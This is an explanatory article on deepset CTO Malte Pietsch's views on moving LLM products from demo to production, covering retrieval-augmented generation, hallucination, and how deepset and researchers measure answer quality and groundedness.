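# Malte Pietsch on language models in business use, retrieval grounding and hallucination

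## Who Malte Pietsch is and why he thinks demos fail in production

Malte Pietsch is the chief technology officer of deepset, a Berlin software company that he founded in 2018 with Milos Rusic and Timo Möller. The company makes tools for building products on top of large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce their answers piece by piece. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known LLM product, on 30 November 2022, Pietsch has argued in talks and interviews that it is now easy to build a demo with an LLM but still hard to build a product that a business can rely on. deepset sells software for the hard part, so this argument also serves his commercial interest.

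### From consulting to Haystack

Pietsch took a master's degree at the Technical University of Munich, did research at Carnegie Mellon University and worked as a data scientist for several start-ups, according to his short biography in the Berlin Buzzwords programme entry for his talk *Connect GPT with your data* (2023). He and his co-founders started deepset with about €5,000 in the bank and no outside investors. They had a few product ideas but did not want to bet on one of them, so they built custom machine-learning systems for large companies, he recalled in *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools*, a transcribed interview for the podcast Category Visionaries. The work was profitable, and he still recommends such a phase to other founders because it taught deepset what its customers struggled with.

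One of those early customers was the aircraft maker Airbus. During that project, Google released BERT, an early language model with the same basic design, the transformer, as the later GPT models. The deepset team trained a version for Airbus's specialist field and also published a German one. *German BERT*, by Chan, Möller and colleagues, lists Pietsch as one of the German model's four authors. Siemens and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, were also early clients, according to James Governor's *Client Profile* of deepset for the analyst firm RedMonk.

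In November 2019 deepset released Haystack, an open-source framework for building language applications. In April 2022 it announced a commercial platform, deepset Cloud, which has been called Haystack Enterprise Platform since 2025. Pietsch compares the two to Spark, a free technology, and Databricks, the company that sells a full platform around it. He told the podcast that developers who know Haystack seldom approve the purchase themselves, but they vouch for the paid product when their employer considers buying it. He was still chief technology officer in 2026, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer, and many of deepset's announcements that autumn concerned public authorities and defence.

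His views are on record mainly in three interviews and a talk. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, he gave the Vector Podcast a long technical interview about search and experimentation. Governor (2023) published the RedMonk interview on 26 April in *Haptics, Hallucinations, Retrieval-Augmentation and a multi-model LLM future* and disclosed that deepset had sponsored the video. Pietsch spoke at Berlin Buzzwords, a developer conference, on 20 June 2023. The Category Visionaries interview is undated, but he refers to the turbulent year after ChatGPT's release as "last year", which suggests 2024. Its transcript renders deepset Cloud as "ViPsat cloud" at one point, and the introduction wrongly calls Pietsch chief executive, so the exact wording is less reliable than the general meaning.

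### What ChatGPT changed

Pietsch told RedMonk that language models had improved, but that interest exploded mainly because OpenAI had given people an easy way to try them. He called this "haptic", because code and programming interfaces are abstract to most people, whereas anyone can type a question and see what comes back. He had spent five years trying to explain his job to his mother, without much success. At Christmas 2022 she told him that she had tried ChatGPT and asked whether this was what he did.

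In its first years deepset had talked mostly to technologists, but now owners and managers called too, among them an elderly legal publisher who wanted something similar without giving away his own information. This is Pietsch's impression as a supplier, and he offered no figures for it. The work had also become easier for developers, who could build a working demo and show it to colleagues far more quickly than before, which helps explain the flood of demos. By the time of the podcast interview he was complaining about the result. He said the previous year had produced many exciting demos, and the industry now had to show business value if it did not want to end as a bubble.

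### Four obstacles and one question about use

The abstract of the Berlin talk contains his most compact account of what stands between a demo and a product. It names four problems.

An LLM normally has no knowledge of a company's own data, because internal manuals and contracts normally aren't in its training text. During training, the model stores part of that text in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, which can give it deep knowledge of public subjects.

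Its knowledge is also out of date, since it ends roughly where the training text ends.

Another problem is hallucination, in which a model fluently and confidently states something that is false or has no support in its sources. Pietsch gave RedMonk the example of a question about Silicon Valley Bank, which had failed a few weeks earlier. He said a GPT model would most likely deny the collapse, or invent a story in which the bank went under in the financial crisis of 2009 and support it with plenty of arguments. Something similar had just happened in a deepset demo. The example shows how the problems are connected, because the model lacked recent information and made up an answer. deepset (2023), in a company blog post, describes the same pattern. A model can also hallucinate when it has been given the right document. Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, in *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*,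 use the term "extrinsic hallucination" for cases in which a model fabricates or misreports information on the basis of material supplied to it.

The last problem on his list is that an LLM's performance is hard to assess. This makes the other problems worse, because a team that cannot measure errors cannot tell whether a change has reduced them.

In the talk, Pietsch proposed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to address missing and outdated knowledge. A RAG system first searches a document collection, then has the model answer from the passages found. He also proposed carefully designed prompts to counter hallucination and user feedback to assess quality.

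For Pietsch, how much a hallucination matters depends on who reads the answer. If a model writes the first draft of a contract, it does the work of a junior lawyer, and a more experienced colleague checks the text anyway. He called that "perfectly fine". When an application answers customers directly, nobody checks the answers first, and he doubted that customers would spot the mistakes.

The distinction is largely sound, but it depends heavily on the checker. Pietsch said that LLM errors are hard to catch because the models are wrong only "from time to time" and sound confident when they are, and his company acknowledges in its blog post that even humans have difficulty detecting hallucinations. A lawyer who skims a well-written draft therefore offers less protection than the distinction suggests. The draft is safe to the extent that the lawyer would also have found the error in a junior's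 work, and a junior's errors may be easier to recognise.

Airbus made a similar distinction in a later project, which deepset's *Question Answering in the Cockpit* describes. Airbus's AI researchers used Haystack to build a system that answers pilots' questions from operating manuals of several thousand pages. They were enthusiastic about the results, especially the system's ability to find the right table cell in under a second. But deepset concedes that the system may be too experimental for "life and death" situations, and recommends it for engineering and pilot training. The system deepset was showcasing was still a prototype, and the Airbus team wanted to make it more robust before any deployment in operations.

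### A pipeline with exchangeable parts

The Airbus system also shows what Haystack is for. Haystack's core is a pipeline, a chain of components that takes a question and returns an answer. In the Airbus system, a pilot's question goes down two branches. On one, a search component selects promising passages of text and a language model looks for the answer in them. The other does the same for tables, because nobody can tell in advance whether the answer will be in text or in a table. A final component compares the confidence values of the candidate answers and picks one. The language model is one of several components, and much of the engineering concerns what reaches it and what happens to its output.

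Pietsch described Haystack to RedMonk as a framework for "pragmatic builders", meaning developers who want to put a language feature into a product, rather than researchers. Such a product needs one chain of components to answer questions and another to take in raw documents, clean them and store them in a database. Haystack gives each type of component a common interface, so a team that starts its prototype with one database and discovers before launch that it needs another can swap them without rewriting the rest of the application. Pietsch said this means nobody has to place "early technology bets". His argument has held up reasonably well, because models have replaced one another so quickly since 2023 that a product tied to any one of them would have quickly become outdated.

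But a common interface guarantees only that the new part fits. A different model may react differently to the same prompt, and a different search component will find different passages, so the quality of the answers can change even if the code doesn't. Every swap requires new testing, which brings back the fourth obstacle on his list.

The commercial platform is supposed to take over the work around the pipeline. Pietsch told the podcast that teams spend too much time on "undifferentiated heavy lifting", work that every company must do but that sets none of them apart. His examples were scaling GPUs, the processors that run the models, efficiently and syncing data from a company's different sources. He thought teams should spend their time on how the application behaves in their own use case. The platform lets them try out many pipeline designs, put one into operation more or less with a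 click and then monitor its quality. He also wanted end users involved early, with a demo after an hour and their feedback soon after, instead of the long sequential projects he still saw. deepset went further in its sales pitch, which Governor quotes, and promised a prototype at breakfast and an integrated service before dinner.

### The forecast and the evidence on it

In the podcast interview, Pietsch predicted that by the end of the year it would become clear which companies in the market could bring customers "over this finish line" and which would remain at the proof of concept, the small trial that shows an idea can work. Taken literally, this was a forecast about suppliers, meaning deepset and its competitors. He gave no number for scoring it. Surveys of business users cannot test it directly, but they can test its underlying assumption, that companies get stuck moving from pilot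 to production.

The closest match is Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). In August and September 2025, the consultancy surveyed 3,235 managers, from directors up to top executives, in six industries and 24 countries. All were directly involved in their companies' AI projects. 25% estimated that at least 40% of their AI experiments had gone into production, but 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months.

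These are estimates by people responsible for the projects, they cover all kinds of AI, and Deloitte earns money by advising companies on the problem it describes. A low rate also doesn't prove failure, since a pilot can be useful by exposing a bad idea. Still, Deloitte's explanation fits Pietsch's account. A small team can run a pilot on clean data in an isolated environment, but production requires security reviews, compliance checks, monitoring, maintenance and connections to existing systems. A project expected to take three months can take 18.

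A newer survey suggests that Pietsch was right about where the difficulty lay but too optimistic about how soon it would sort the market. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers that the consultancy McKinsey collected from 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among organisations that use AI, 44% were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. The share still experimenting fell from 32% to 22%, but the share running pilots rose from 30% to 34%. More than half of these organisations had therefore not got beyond the pilot stage about a year and a half after the date by which Pietsch expected matters to become clear. At companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 54% of respondents reported scaling, against a third at smaller ones.

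deepset's own record is difficult to place on this scale. In figures that AI Engineer repeats from the company's product materials, the European Commission's platform had 316 pipelines "in staging or production". Staging is the test environment before release, so the number does not reveal how many had crossed the line.

Two engineers at the drug and technology company Merck described their own project in April 2025, in PyCon DE & PyData's *Lessons learned in bringing a RAG chatbot ... to production*. Their chatbot serves research and development experts and draws on more than 50,000 documents from over 20 SharePoint sites and other sources. The engineers agree with Pietsch that the prototype is the easy part. They say it often takes only days, and they name LangChain, a competitor of Haystack, as a tool for building it. Their experience also supports his point about assessment, because they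 had no fixed set of correct answers to test against and had to build their own evaluation system.

They differ from him in putting a robust data pipeline first among the three technical factors to which they attribute their success. The pipeline keeps the documents in step with their sources and reproduces each user's access rights. This is close to what Pietsch calls undifferentiated heavy lifting. A supplier can provide connectors and a syncing mechanism, but the rules on who may read which file on which of 20 sites differ in every company, and an error there could show confidential material to the wrong colleague. The four obstacles in the Berlin talk all concern the model, so they cover neither this problem nor the people who are meant to use the result. At Merck, the engineers ran training sessions and regular office hours to get the researchers to adopt the chatbot.

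## How retrieval ties answers to documents, and where it fails

A RAG system first prepares its documents and later answers questions from them. Aalto University's course page *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also divides the process this way.

### From document to answer

To prepare the documents, the software splits them into passages, often a paragraph or two long. An embedding model, a neural network usually much smaller than the LLM, then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software saves the passages and their vectors in the document store.

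Splitting a document badly can separate a rule from its exception or a table from its heading. A speaker at Berlin Buzzwords, Pietsch's old conference, blamed poor splitting for much of the trouble with company chatbots (*Why Chatbots Still Fail*, 2025).

When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too. The retriever, the component that selects passages, compares this vector with those in the store. A common measure is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

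score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's vector. The retriever ranks the passages by score and returns the top few, often between three and ten.

An older method, BM25, compares words instead. It ranks a passage highly if the question's rarer words occur in it often. This works well for part numbers and surnames but misses passages that use synonyms, so many systems combine the two methods. In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mala, Gezici and Giannotti got the best results from a mixture that gave 70% of the weight to a word-based retriever and 30% to a vector-based one. A reranker model then processed the question together with each candidate passage and improved the order again.

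The software puts the retrieved passages and the question into one prompt, and the LLM writes an answer. The user sees the answer and, in a well-made product, those passages too. The LLM itself does not change, so a company can update the information the system uses by adding a document.

Pietsch described the same process to RedMonk and claimed that the documents ground the answer in facts and that a reader can trace the answer back to them. Being able to trace an answer matters to him as much as grounding it, because in his abstract for Berlin Buzzwords he explains the problem of hallucination partly as the difficulty of knowing which sources a model has used.

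He also said that everything the model generates is then based on the customer's documents, which is too strong. The passages are added to the prompt, but the model still has what it learned in training, and nothing in the design forces it to answer from the passages.

### The Silicon Valley Bank question

Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, and models trained before then were prone to the false answers that Pietsch described. deepset turned his example into a public demo. The code, in Hugging Face's *Retrieval Augmentation with Haystack*, sends the user's question to a plain GPT model, then to a pipeline with retrieval, and shows both answers. Users could choose whether the second pipeline searched a local document store or the web. The latest change in the file list of deepset's *retrieval-augmentation-svb* comes from a user called "malte".

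Suppose the store contains a news report of 11 March 2023 on Silicon Valley Bank's closure. The question "Did Silicon Valley Bank collapse?" is close in meaning to the report, so the retriever ranks the report near the top, and the prompt now includes the event and its date. The model only has to restate a sentence from the prompt. The model itself has not changed, so without the report it would give the old answer again.

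If a basic retriever misses the report, it still returns the highest-scoring passages it has, perhaps a 2021 profile of the bank and an article about the bank failures of 2008. The model may respond that these passages don't answer the question, or it may rely on its training and answer that the bank didn't collapse. It may also combine the two passages into a false account of the bank collapsing during the financial crisis. That would be the story Pietsch warned about, and readers would have more reason to believe it because it would come with real documents.

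The demo's source box showed the beginning of the first document on the retriever's list, whether or not the answer drew on it.

### What the prompt can and cannot do

In his Berlin abstract, Pietsch promised to show prompts that "minimize hallucination". deepset's *Writing Prompts in Haystack Enterprise Platform* includes current examples of such prompts. They instruct the model to answer only from the documents provided, to ignore documents that don't contain the answer and not to make things up. If the documents contain nothing relevant, the model should say so.

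This last instruction gives the model an acceptable way to decline. LLMs are trained to complete text and therefore try to answer even when they lack the knowledge, as Nguyen (2023) explained in *What Is Retrieval Augmented Generation?* on deepset's blog.

The prompt also numbers the passages and tells the model to put the right number in square brackets after each piece of information. deepset's *Enable References for Generated Answers* recommends this for traceability, and the platform's RAG templates include it by default. But the model generates these numbers the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so a reference can also be wrong, and readers have to open the document to find out.

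One version of the prompt adds each document's creation date, which would help a model prefer the March 2023 report to the 2021 profile, but only if the dates are correct. In deepset's sample output, six documents are all dated 19 August 2004, although one of them discusses a change to the programming language Python that its developers first proposed in 2019.

Mala and colleagues used a stricter prompt that told models to judge whether the passages were sufficient before answering, but the models still hallucinated often. An instruction makes a behaviour more likely, but the software does not enforce it.

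### Pietsch's early work on retrievers

Two years before the Berlin talk, Pietsch helped measure how often a retriever finds the right passage. Training data for question answering was scarce in languages other than English, and Möller, Risch and Pietsch (2021) set out to supply it for German in *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR*.

For GermanQuAD, Pietsch and his colleagues mostly avoided anonymous crowd workers and trained students and an expert annotator in a two-hour workshop. The annotators read passages from German Wikipedia, wrote questions about them and marked the answers in the text. They had to use synonyms and a different word order where possible, so that a model could not succeed just by matching words. Each question also had to make sense on its own. "When did Israel join the OECD?" was acceptable, but "What year did Albert die?" was not, because it is unclear which Albert is meant.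 The dataset has 13,722 questions, 2,204 of them reserved for testing.

A model trained on machine-translated English data to pick answers out of a given passage matched a reference answer exactly on 47.2% of the test questions. Further training on GermanQuAD raised this to 58.7%.

GermanDPR adapted the data for training a retriever. The team paired each question with the passage that held its answer and with three decoys that BM25 had ranked as similar but that lacked the answer. They then trained two German BERT models, one to turn questions into vectors and one for passages, and compared the vectors by dot product. In a search of all 2.8 million passages of German Wikipedia, this retriever placed the right passage among its first ten results for 60.98% of the questions, compared with 46.54% for BM25.

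These are deepset's results on its own data, and the rule against repeating the passage's words made the test harder for BM25. BM25 has an easier task when an engineer types in an error code exactly as it appears in the manual. Mala and colleagues, working in English with newer retrievers, found instead that BM25 beat all three of their vector-based retrievers on both of their datasets. A company therefore has to test retrievers on its own questions, and the exchangeable parts Pietsch argues for make that easier. A model can't restate a passage it doesn't receive, and even the better of deepset's 2021 retrievers left the right passage out of its top ten for almost four questions in ten.

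### Legal research as a test case

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy RAG products in large numbers, and the sellers made bold promises. The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) quotes one legal research company that spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations with methods such as RAG, another that spoke of avoiding them, and a third that guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these products in *Hallucination-Free?*. They put a set of legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4, a general-purpose model. They had registered the questions in advance, which prevented them from choosing questions to suit a result. An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law or the facts wrong, or if it was "misgrounded", meaning that it described the law correctly but cited a source that did not support it (summary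 reprinted by infoDOCKET, 2024).

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and Lexis+ AI on 17%, according to the chart reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 60% fewer questions than GPT-4, and Westlaw on about a quarter fewer. An earlier summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, put Westlaw slightly higher, at more than 34%, and the other Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, at more than 17%.

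The comparison supports Pietsch's first benefit, though it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The products, which outsiders cannot inspect, differ from GPT-4 in their document collections, prompts and possibly models. The misgrounded answers count against his second benefit. They cite real documents that don't support the point, and a lawyer can discover this only by checking the citation. The rates are also dated. A later article, LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), advises caution because the study seems to have used older versions of the products.

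### Three places where an answer can go wrong

Because the legal products are closed, a company cannot work out from the Stanford figures what to repair. An answer can fail because the retriever selected the wrong passage, the model ignored or distorted the right one, or the document itself was false or out of date, and each of these needs a different repair.

Mala and colleagues, whose undated paper cites work from 2026, tested the retriever before testing the complete system. A retriever scores 1 if it ranks all the needed passages first. Their best combination scored 0.87 on HaluBench, where one passage is enough to answer each question. It scored only 0.39 on HotpotQA, where each answer requires two passages and the data contain deliberate distractors. Questions that draw on several documents, such as a contract and its later amendment, are common in companies, and retrieval still has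 serious trouble with them.

They then gave three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, passages from either a weaker retriever or this best combination. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified each answer as correct, hallucinated or declined. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with about 95% of its classifications. The table shows the results for 1,200 HotpotQA questions, with the weaker retriever's figure first.

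| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 0.3% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 30.8% | 99.3% → 60.1% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 37.8% → 49.3% | 9.3% → 16.0% | 52.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 37.9% → 46.3% | 13.4% → 16.7% | 48.7% → 37.0% |

Better retrieval produced more correct answers but also more hallucinations, because the models declined to answer less often. More relevant text seems to have made them more likely to answer, even when the text was not quite sufficient. On financial questions, Qwen3's correct answers rose from 18.5% to 30%, but its hallucinations rose from 18.5% to 36%. There were exceptions, such as RAGTruth, one of HaluBench's six sources, where Qwen3 hallucinated slightly less with the better retriever. The paper concludes that robust retrieval is essential for reducing hallucinations, but this fits its own tables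 poorly.

Whether the extra answers are worth the extra errors depends on the reader, as in Pietsch's comparison of the contract draft with the customer application. An analyst who checks everything may prefer Qwen3 with the better retriever, while a customer would often be better served by a system that reports when it has found nothing. All three models are tiny by late-2026 standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

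One of the paper's examples shows distortion. The question is which other country the queen who launched the Danish royal yacht *Dannebrog* was queen of between 1918 and 1944. With retrieval, one model correctly answered Iceland, another answered Denmark, and the third named the right queen, Alexandrine, but gave 1832 to 1863 as her years as queen of Iceland.

Researchers can study distortion separately by giving the model the right documents instead of using a retriever, as Stolfo (2024) did on two of three datasets in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*. A substantial share of the sentences in correct or partly correct answers still had no support in those documents or in the training text that Stolfo searched. Larger models did better, but about a quarter of the outputs that contained a correct answer from the largest, Falcon 180B, lacked such support. The experiment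 shows that perfect retrieval would not have been enough to ground every answer at the time, but the models are long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

Neither a better retriever nor a more faithful model helps when the source is bad. If the document store's best match on Silicon Valley Bank is an analyst's note from February 2023 that calls the bank sound, a faithful model will report that the bank is sound and cite the note correctly. The fix is to maintain the documents, the work that the Merck engineers put first.

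### Reduction and cure

Pietsch can fairly reply that he offered retrieval as a way to reduce hallucinations. He told RedMonk that deepset was working with customers on how to spot and reduce them, and the headline of the bank demo also used the word "reduce". The legal test supports this modest claim. Mala and colleagues' tables don't refute it, since they compare two retrievers, not a system with and without retrieval.

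The reply doesn't cover everything Pietsch's company published. For example, Nguyen wrote that RAG turns an LLM into "a highly skilled domain expert" that can provide reliable information within seconds. A buyer who took this literally might stop having people check the answers, though a system with a 17% error rate would still need those checks.

### Long prompts and agents

In 2023 the retriever also had to be selective because models accepted only short prompts. Nguyen pointed out that a collection of around 1,000 documents would not fit into most models. Current models accept far more text, so a team can include fifty passages in the prompt instead of five, or a whole manual. The prompt is then more likely to contain the right passage, but with more irrelevant text around it.

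At a research seminar in September 2025, Qingyao Ai of Tsinghua University warned that longer prompts cost more and can make answers worse, especially when the task needs complex reasoning (recorded in Hagen, Mothe and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Ai was presenting an alternative that builds the documents into the model's parameters, which gave Ai a reason to stress these drawbacks. But Mala and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often overlooked evidence in the middle of a long text. Long prompts make retrieval easier for many companies, but those companies still need it.

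Agents, which are models that can use tools and decide for themselves when to do so, change the order of the steps. In the 2023 bank demo, the user pressed a button to choose between the local store and the web. One of deepset's current sample prompts leaves this choice to the model, with instructions to use a web search tool rather than its own knowledge if the answer is not in the documents. An agent that found only the 2021 profile of Silicon Valley Bank could search again and find the bank's closure.

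This can repair many retrieval errors, provided the model detects that its passages are insufficient. The small models in Mala and colleagues' tests were bad at this. Gemma 2 declined almost every question with one retriever and gave hundreds of unsupported answers with the other. The tests did not include current frontier models, which are much more capable. A web search also takes the system outside the company's vetted documents, which were a main reason for using RAG.

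The seminar's participants still considered how to design search engines for agents an open question. One working group noted that developers had built retrieval systems for people, who skim a list of results and discard the bad ones, and that this format may not suit an LLM. Agents also make Pietsch's second benefit harder to deliver. If an agent runs five searches, a reader who wants to know why it gave its answer needs to see the queries and the discarded results as well as the cited passages.

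## Measuring and monitoring the quality of answers

The last obstacle on Pietsch's Berlin list was that LLM performance is hard to assess. Ordinary software usually has one correct output for a given input, so a test can check for it, but a question in plain language can have dozens of correct answers that look nothing alike.

### Comparing words

The simplest tests need a list of questions and, for each one, a reference answer that a person has written or marked in a text. Exact match gives 1 if the system's answer is identical to the reference and 0 if it isn't. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision (P), the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer:

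F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

deepset uses the example of a question about what Disneyland Paris cost to build. The reference was "a construction budget of US$2.3 billion", and the system answered "US$2.3 billion". Exact match is 0. Every word of the answer is in the reference, so P is 1. But the answer contains only two of the reference's five words (the calculation ignores "a"), so R is 0.4 and F1 is 0.57.

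Suppose the reference is "around 30 percent" and the answer is "nearly a third". Most readers would accept the answer, but the two have no word in common, so both scores are 0. deepset points out that "one hundred percent" and "100 %" fail in the same way. F1 can also be too high. If the reference is "30 days after delivery" and the system answers "90 days after delivery", three of the four words match, so the wrong answer gets an F1 of 0.75.

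### Comparing meanings

*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller et al., 2021), which Pietsch wrote with three deepset colleagues, proposed semantic answer similarity (SAS), a score for how close two answers are in meaning. SAS uses a cross-encoder, a language model that processes two texts together. The model takes the reference answer and the system's answer, separated by a special marker, and returns a number from 0 (different meanings) to 1 (the same meaning). In the paper's opening example, the question is how many plant species live in the Amazon region, the reference answer is "40,000" and the system's answer is "tens of thousands". The system's answer scores 0 on exact match and F1 and 0.55 on SAS, and the human rating is 0.50.

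The English cross-encoder had been trained on a public collection of sentence pairs rated for similarity. No such model existed for German, so the team trained one on a machine translation of the same collection.

To test SAS, the authors compared it with human ratings. They took 942 pairs of answers from SQuAD, an English dataset, and 425 from deepset's own GermanQuAD. Each pair contained two people's answers to the same question. Two authors rated every pair as dissimilar, approximately similar or equivalent, and a third decided when they disagreed. Another 3,658 pairs came from NQ-open, for which other researchers had already rated the answers of real systems against a reference.

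The table shows how closely some of the scores followed the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The first figure is for pairs with no words in common, and the second is for pairs that share some words. METEOR is an older word-based score that also uses a dictionary of synonyms, and BERTScore compares the vectors of individual words.

| Score | SQuAD | GermanQuAD | NQ-open |
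|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.00 / 0.60 | 0.00 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.37 |
| METEOR | 0.38 / 0.45 | not available | 0.21 / 0.30 |
| BERTScore (trained version) | 0.52 / 0.70 | 0.41 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.38 |
| SAS | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.54 |
| One human rater against another | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.57 | not reported |

SAS did best of the eight scores in every column. It even beat the human raters on pairs with some words in common, but that comparison favors SAS because the authors measured it against the majority vote and the two raters only against each other.

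The weakest result matters most for a company because it comes from NQ-open, the only one of the three datasets with answers from real systems. SAS was meant to handle answer pairs that share no words, but for such pairs in NQ-open its correlation was only 0.31. On a second measure, which considers only the order of the scores, SAS reached 0.13 for these pairs and METEOR 0.16.

The authors acknowledge that a cross-encoder cannot process the reference answers in advance, as a model that turns each text into a separate vector can. They also acknowledge that the training pairs were general sentences, not answers to questions. They leave the study of where SAS and human raters disagree to future work, and recommend using scores like SAS alongside word-based ones.

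Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022) followed up on that work in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* and thanked Pietsch for his support. Names caused the largest group of errors, and numbers and dates also caused some. SAS scored the pair "11" and "eleven" 0.09 in one order and 0.89 in the other. It took about ten minutes to score NQ-open on their computer, while word-based metrics took about ten seconds.

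deepset published an awkward example of its own. Asked who told the story of the Prodigal Son, a system named a Reverend Robert Wilkins instead of Jesus Christ and got 0.48, perhaps because both are persons. "Denmark", a reasonable answer to a question about the origin of the surname Andersen, got 0.47. No pass mark can accept the second answer and reject the first. The sample code loads a different model from the one in the paper, so the two scores only illustrate the problem, but deepset noticed the same weakness with dates and numbers. It advises teams to calculate exact match, F1 and SAS together and to check some answers by hand.

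Haystack still includes SAS, and deepset's *SASEvaluator* describes a component that returns the average score over all test questions. That average can be good even when a few amounts or deadlines are wrong, and these are often the errors that matter most in a contract or manual.

### Checking an answer against its sources

SAS is of little use once a product is live, because users ask questions for which nobody has written a reference answer. Software can instead check whether the passages the system retrieved support its answer.

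deepset's *Detecting LLM Hallucinations in Haystack* (2023) introduced a component for this on 16 August 2023. It comes after the LLM in the pipeline and compares each sentence of the answer with the source documents. It then puts the sentence into one of four categories: full support, partial support, no support or contradiction. The demo used transcripts of earnings calls, one of which reported an operating income of $18.2 billion, down 17% on the previous year. The sentence "Operating income fell by 17%" should therefore get full support, and "Operating income rose by 17%" should count as a contradiction.

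deepset describes the underlying score as a measure of semantic similarity. Similarity alone cannot separate those two sentences, which differ by one word, so the detector has to learn the difference from examples. deepset trained it on data from researchers at Ohio State University, using DeBERTa, a model much smaller than the LLMs it checks. The company reported that its version beat the researchers' best model by ten points but did not name the measure.

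In the demo, the LLM invented answers about an event and a company that the transcripts did not cover, and the detector flagged these answers. deepset had used a weak prompt to provoke such errors. A product team can hide flagged sentences or show them with a warning, depending on how much precision the application needs.

The next step was a dashboard, which deepset's *Evaluating LLM Answers with the Groundedness Score* announced on 9 January 2024. A specialised language model scores each answer for groundedness, the degree to which the retrieved passages support it, and the dashboard shows the result for a period of one to 60 days. A sample pipeline has a score of 0.64, which the dashboard labels "Poor". Teams can use the score to compare LLMs, prompts and retrievers.

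In DBTA's *deepset Debuts Quantifiable LLM Response Accuracy with Latest Capability*, Mathis Lucka, then deepset's head of product, explained why the company built the dashboard. He said hallucination affected models from GPT-4 to the smaller open-source ones and was "a problem for all of them, even with RAG". This is more candid than some of deepset's marketing for retrieval, though the company also had a commercial reason to mention the problem because it was by then selling the dashboard.

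The same release included a tool that splits an answer into statements and adds a citation to each. These citations come from a separate component, unlike reference numbers that an LLM writes itself, and deepset says they work reliably with every type of LLM. Because the tool adds them after the LLM has written the answer, they identify a passage that fits the statement, which may not be the passage the LLM used.

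A grounded answer can still be false if its source is wrong, as with the February 2023 note on Silicon Valley Bank. deepset's own definition allows for this, but its press release, *Industry-First Observability Features Elevate Trust in Generative AI Applications* (2024), wrongly called the score a measure of "factuality". The score is still useful because it lets software check thousands of answers against the documents, while people who know the subject keep the documents correct.

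### The 40% saving

The dashboard also shows how often answers draw on the document at each position in the retriever's list. In one example, deepset had been giving the LLM ten documents per question and found that only 5% of answers used the last four. It cut the number to six and claimed to have "saved 40% in LLM costs".

The figure is the share of documents removed. In the same post, deepset notes that customers pay for the answers an LLM writes as well as the text it receives. Suppose each document has 200 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), the instructions and question together have 300, and the answer has 200, with each answer token priced at five times an input token. Cutting the documents from ten to six then lowers the cost per question from 3,300 units to 2,500, a saving of 24%.

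The 5% is also doubtful. The tenth document, the least used, accounts for 1.94% of the references in deepset's screenshot, so the last four together must account for at least 7.8%. The 5% and the screenshot's percentages may measure different things. deepset did not report whether any answers got worse after the cut. The method makes sense, and a team can test it by running the same questions with ten documents and with six.

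In a second example, by contrast, the fifth document was used as often as the first, which deepset took as a sign of poor retrieval. That is plausible, but the example contains only 29 references, five to each of these two documents.

### Finding the weak component

An overall score shows that a pipeline has a problem but not where it is. Take an invented system that receives 1,000 questions. The retriever finds the right passage for 90% of them, and the LLM uses that passage faithfully in 95% of those cases:

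0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

So 855 answers are well grounded, meaning they faithfully restate the right passage. In 45 cases the LLM distorts the passage, and in 100 it never receives it. A perfect LLM would raise the total to 900. Keeping the old LLM and improving the retriever from 90% to 95% would raise it to about 903. Lucka made the same point without numbers in The AI Summit London's *Exploring LLMs* (2023), where he called retrieving the right information "the hard problem" in company search.

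A groundedness score would miss some of the 100 retrieval failures. If the retriever returns the manual for the wrong machine and the LLM summarises it accurately, the answer gets a high score. The team therefore also needs a set of questions for which someone has marked the right passage, such as the one Pietsch and his colleagues built for German.

### How reliable the automatic checks are

Detectors and dashboards rely on models that make mistakes too. The toolkit paper *SIRIN* (2026) compares several detectors on question answering with RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the hallucinations. It uses the F1 formula again, but here precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. A DeBERTa model, from the same family as deepset's 2023 detector, scored 51.4 out of 100.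 GPT-5.4-mini, given only instructions, scored 60.0, and Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model trained for the task, scored 71.4. On summaries, the DeBERTa model scored only 14.0. These figures don't measure deepset's own detector, which was trained differently, but they are a reason to ask for its results.

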